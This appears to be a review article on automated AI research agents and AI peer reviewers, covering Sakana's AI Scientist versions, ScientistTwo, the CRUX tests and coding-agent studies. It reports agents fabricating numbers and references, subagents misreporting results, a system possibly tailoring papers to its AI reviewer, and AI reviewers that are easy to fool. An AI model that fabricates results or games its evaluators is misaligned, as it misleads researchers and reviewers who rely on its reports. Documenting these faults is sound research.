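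Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the project, agreed with the critics about the quality of the current papers. He called them "okay but not great", with some truly creative ideas but poor execution and an argument that was not coherent. He disagrees with the critics about what comes next, predicting a short period of "slop and garbage" followed by systems that are far better at science than people. He thinks the AI Scientist marks the start of rapid scientific advances. Excellent papers would resolve Schneider's objection, which is about how low the bar was, but not Liakata's, which is about whether people should have a part in the work at all.

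### Mass submissions

Beel's team had warned about what Clune called "slop". It feared that researchers would use tools like v1 to make small changes to existing code and settings, producing large numbers of papers that look new but add little, and that these would swamp already overworked reviewers. It recalled SciGen, an earlier program whose nonsense papers some conferences had accepted. Papers by newer systems take far more effort to dismiss than SciGen's, which made no sense to anyone who read them properly. For example, the team found the 57% overlap only by going through the code.

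v2 makes the economics worse for reviewers. Clune estimated that it produced the workshop paper in 15 hours for about $140. This is well above the $6 to $15 of a v1 paper, and each discarded manuscript presumably adds to the bill. But Schneider pointed out that a graduate student might need a full semester for a first accepted workshop paper. Someone who wanted a longer list of publications could pay for twenty manuscripts, skip the careful reading that Sakana's team did and leave the selecting to the reviewers.

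Beel's team wanted publishers to reject papers generated entirely by AI for now, and ICLR has a similar policy. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that "strict rules" bar purely AI-written papers from the main conference. Authors who use AI for part of the work must state how they used it. Sui expects AI-written papers to make the situation "much worse" and admitted that conferences and journals usually cannot reliably detect them.

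Without a way to detect AI-generated papers, a ban mainly stops people who are honest about using AI. Beel's team proposed a standard format for marking which passages of a paper an AI had generated, edited or suggested, and Sakana says that it watermarks all of its system's papers and wants others to do the same. Either would help reviewers sort papers from cooperative authors, but labels have the same weakness as a ban, because someone padding a publication list has a strong incentive to leave them off. Aaron Schein, an organiser of the workshop that hosted Sakana's test, doubted that anything could take away the ability to generate such papers.

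Some conferences have also begun to use AI to improve submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, ran an *Experimental Program* that used a tool based on Google's Gemini model to offer authors feedback on their papers before the 2026 deadline. The organisers hoped that it would catch technical mistakes before submission. Beel's team had predicted a similar use, expecting that AI would soon be useful as a critic for both authors and reviewers. Such feedback may improve individual papers, but it does not limit how many an author submits.

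## Tests of newer research agents and of machine reviewers

Beel's team ran v1 on a single language model from May 2024, so the test could not show whether the faults came from that model or from this way of automating research. The team expected better models to remove most of them. Sakana and its academic partners tried to measure the effect of better models in their *Nature* article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026). They had the AI Scientist write papers with models ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 and plotted the papers' scores against each model's release date. Scores rose with later release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). With recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

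The rise in scores supports Beel's forecast, but less strongly than it seems. The plot combines papers by v1 and v2, so part of the rise may be due to Sakana's redesign. The scores also came from Sakana's own Automated Reviewer, so the trend depends on that reviewer's accuracy.

### How accurate is the Automated Reviewer?

In Beel's test on ten human-written papers, the Automated Reviewer rejected nine. The *Nature* article uses a later version, in which the language model writes five reviews of a paper, then reads them all and makes a decision in the role of area chair. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a second set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones. Human reviewers in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment scored 66%.

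ICLR 2025 accepted 32% of submitted papers. At that rate, a reviewer who rejects every paper without judging it agrees with the conference's decisions 68% of the time, which is an accuracy of 68%. Balanced accuracy averages the reviewer's success rates on accepted papers (0%) and rejected papers (100%), giving 50%, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

Despite having the same average, the Automated Reviewer accepted far more papers than the human reviewers did. On the 2025 papers, it accepted 83% of those that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 48% and 17%. At the imaginary conference, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62 papers, including 35 that the conference had turned down, and the human reviewers would accept about 27, including 12 that had been turned down.

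Beel's finding that the reviewer rejects almost everything no longer holds, but the new version is too lenient. That is arguably worse in a tool for grading AI papers, where the main worry is weak work that looks good. Leniency alone would not produce a rising trend, since it applies to old and new models alike. But a reviewer that reads only the manuscript will also give a newer model credit for writing better, whether or not its experiments have improved.

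### AI reviews against expert reviews

Some AI reviews are now very good feedback. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts wrote 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

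OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one twice, swapping their order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won in 132 of 134 pairs and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs blind and together chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. When claims in the reviews were checked against the manuscripts, 57 of 1,039 from the AI reviews were wrong (5%), compared with 152 of 956 from the human reviews (16%).

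Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in AI style, so a preference for AI prose may not explain the AI judge's ratings. The editors' verdict is weaker evidence than the count of wrong claims, because the editors had not read the manuscripts and could judge only how helpful a review seemed. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that a language model had generated the criteria for comparison and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields.

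King and Worthington did not test whether an AI can decide which papers deserve publication. Their result is therefore compatible with the Automated Reviewer's many wrong acceptances, because a model may list a paper's faults well and still fail to identify which ones justify rejection.

The rapidPeer authors also wanted honest comments and, unlike some authors, had no reason to trick the reviewer. In July 2026, *Science News* published a report by Ananya (2026), *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. King and Worthington themselves list manipulation among the known risks. An automated research agent could cause a similar problem without anyone intending it if it keeps revising a paper until an AI reviewer approves it.

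### Looking at the code as well as the paper

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only the manuscript. They gave three commercial coding agents short guidelines and a broad topic, and the agents chose the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

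Each paper went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI tool that scores papers on ICLR's scale, reviewed only the manuscript. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper and its files by hand.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
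| Mean score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Mean score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or methods that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers looked as good as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42, when judged on the manuscript alone. All three agents' scores fell when the review also covered the code and logs. Some of the drop may come from the change of reviewer, but the manual inspection found specific faults, including numbers that no experiment had produced and comparisons with methods the agent never ran. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

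They also tested the Stanford reviewer on 200 human-written papers. On average, human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, but the Stanford reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. The researchers judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Sakana's reviewer showed a similar pattern. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a more favorable result from the tool's makers, that its scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two humans' scores agree with each other. These results can both be true because human reviewers often disagree.

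The table also helps show whether errors come from the model or the system. All three agents worked under the same guidelines, so their differences must come mainly from the models and their coding tools. In Beel's test, four of v1's seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Kimi Code did no better on a similar measure, while Codex had mismatches in only 5% of its papers. Fabrication therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and is not an unavoidable fault of research agents.

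Codex was honest about its work, but its research was modest. It often described its papers as pilot studies, and 41% of them had experiments too small to settle the question, for example with one small dataset or a single run. When the team repeated eight of Codex's topics on much faster graphics cards, the average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The team did not put any human papers through the same inspection of code and logs, so nobody knows how many of them would have failed it.

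### Six days on an unpublished question

The CRUX project gave agents a harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). In its "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look up the result, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

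The team used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike what it was given before. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 for running costs, and separate credits for graphics cards. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

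The agents handled the engineering, searching the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This is a large change from v1, which failed to complete five of twelve small experiments in Beel's test. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors still rated both papers as clear rejections, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued from its failures that no such detector could work. The grader Viet Nguyen called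 this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Neither agent started again, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also lost track of explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents' response to criticism bears most directly on Beel's complaint that v1 could not assess its own results. Each agent could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the PDF. This internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also put too much weight on the Stanford reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. So the agents could detect serious faults but could not work out how to address them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, with only two papers, both bad, they cannot tell whether the internal reviewer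 recognises quality or just rejects everything. The same doubt arose in Beel's evaluation, where seven papers were rejected.

The team found no sign that the agents had faked results to make a paper more attractive. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they graded. They may also have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated the table-data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. The model found a realistic dataset, an improvement on Opus 4.8, but spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and stronger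 models have appeared since.

### Beating published results

Google's ScientistTwo has the most impressive results of any research agent discussed here. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 problems from recent papers at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, along with the papers' code. For each problem, the system looks for weaknesses in the published method, proposes ideas to fix them, and tests these on a small part of the data before running the full benchmark. It then removes components one at a time to see which matter, writes a paper, and runs further experiments in response to an AI reviewer.

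ScientistTwo improved on the published result in 86 of the 107 cases. The average gain was 25%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains pull up the average. ScientistTwo's own programs ran these comparisons, and its agents judged whether a result was better. Because it tries many ideas on the full benchmark and keeps the best, some of the smaller gains may be luck. Even so, 86 successes are far more than Beel saw from v1.

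No human reviewer graded the 86 papers. ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer, would have accepted 92% of them, but ScientistTwo uses ScholarPeer to revise its drafts. The Stanford reviewer, which ScientistTwo did not use, would have accepted 72%, compared with 76% of a sample of human papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and 97% of ICML 2026 spotlight papers. The 72% is not strong evidence of conference quality, because the Stanford reviewer also accepts many rejected human papers. It did score ScientistTwo's papers higher than three by the older AI Scientist-v2, with averages of 5.7 and 2.5.

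There is also slight evidence that the system tailors its papers to its reviewer. On the ICML problems, a second round of revision raised the average ScholarPeer score from 6.9 to 7.6, while the average Stanford score fell from 5.8 to 5.7. The first round had raised the acceptance rate with both reviewers.

Nam and colleagues also audited 49 of the papers for the kind of fault that Beel had found. They found no invented references among the 1,814 cited, and they could reproduce every reported score from the code. Before a repair step, however, 19 of the references, or about 1%, were invented. Another repair step dealt with descriptions of methods that did not match the code, which had affected 11 of the 49 papers. *ScientistOne* (2026), which introduced this form of audit, found that up to 21% of references in papers by earlier systems were invented. Designers can evidently prevent many of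 these faults by building checks into a research agent.

ScientistTwo ran partly on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed in the CRUX test, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. An important difference between the tasks was that ScientistTwo started from a working method and a number to beat, so it could tell at every step whether an idea had helped, while the CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The graders differed too, and ScientistTwo's papers might have fared worse if the original researchers had graded them.

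### Sakana's third version

Sakana released its own new system, the Agentic Scientist (v3), in October 2026. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the loose checks in earlier versions could lead to weak validation of experiments. In v3, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of requirements before a second agent writes any code. The system then checks the result against the list, separately from whether the score went up. Later stages add baselines and repeated runs, and another agent compares the generated paper's claims with the data.

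This design addresses the fault in Beel's e-fold experiment, where the code ran but never varied the quantity under study. A requirement that e take four different values would have exposed the mistake. But the system drafts its own requirements, so it can still omit the one needed to catch an error.

A paper written with a development version of v3 was accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. It was the only paper the team submitted from this work, which avoids the selection among manuscripts that complicated v2's workshop result. But people steered the research and made limited edits to the text, so the acceptance is evidence for v3 as an assistant rather than as an independent researcher. Sakana again used its own AI reviewer to produce proxy scores for v3's manuscripts. Some of v3's autonomous work has a firmer measure than these scores. An optimisation method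 it developed matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard algorithm, on five of seven unseen control tasks.

### Agents' decisions compared with researchers'

The CRUX agents' main weakness was judgement, and a larger comparison suggests a similar weakness. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared 456 runs by research agents with 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Given similar background, the agents often did not make the same key decisions as the human researchers. The comparison measures only similarity, so the agents' different decisions were not necessarily worse.

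The choice of grader matters less in mathematics, where a computer can check an AI's formal proof step by step.
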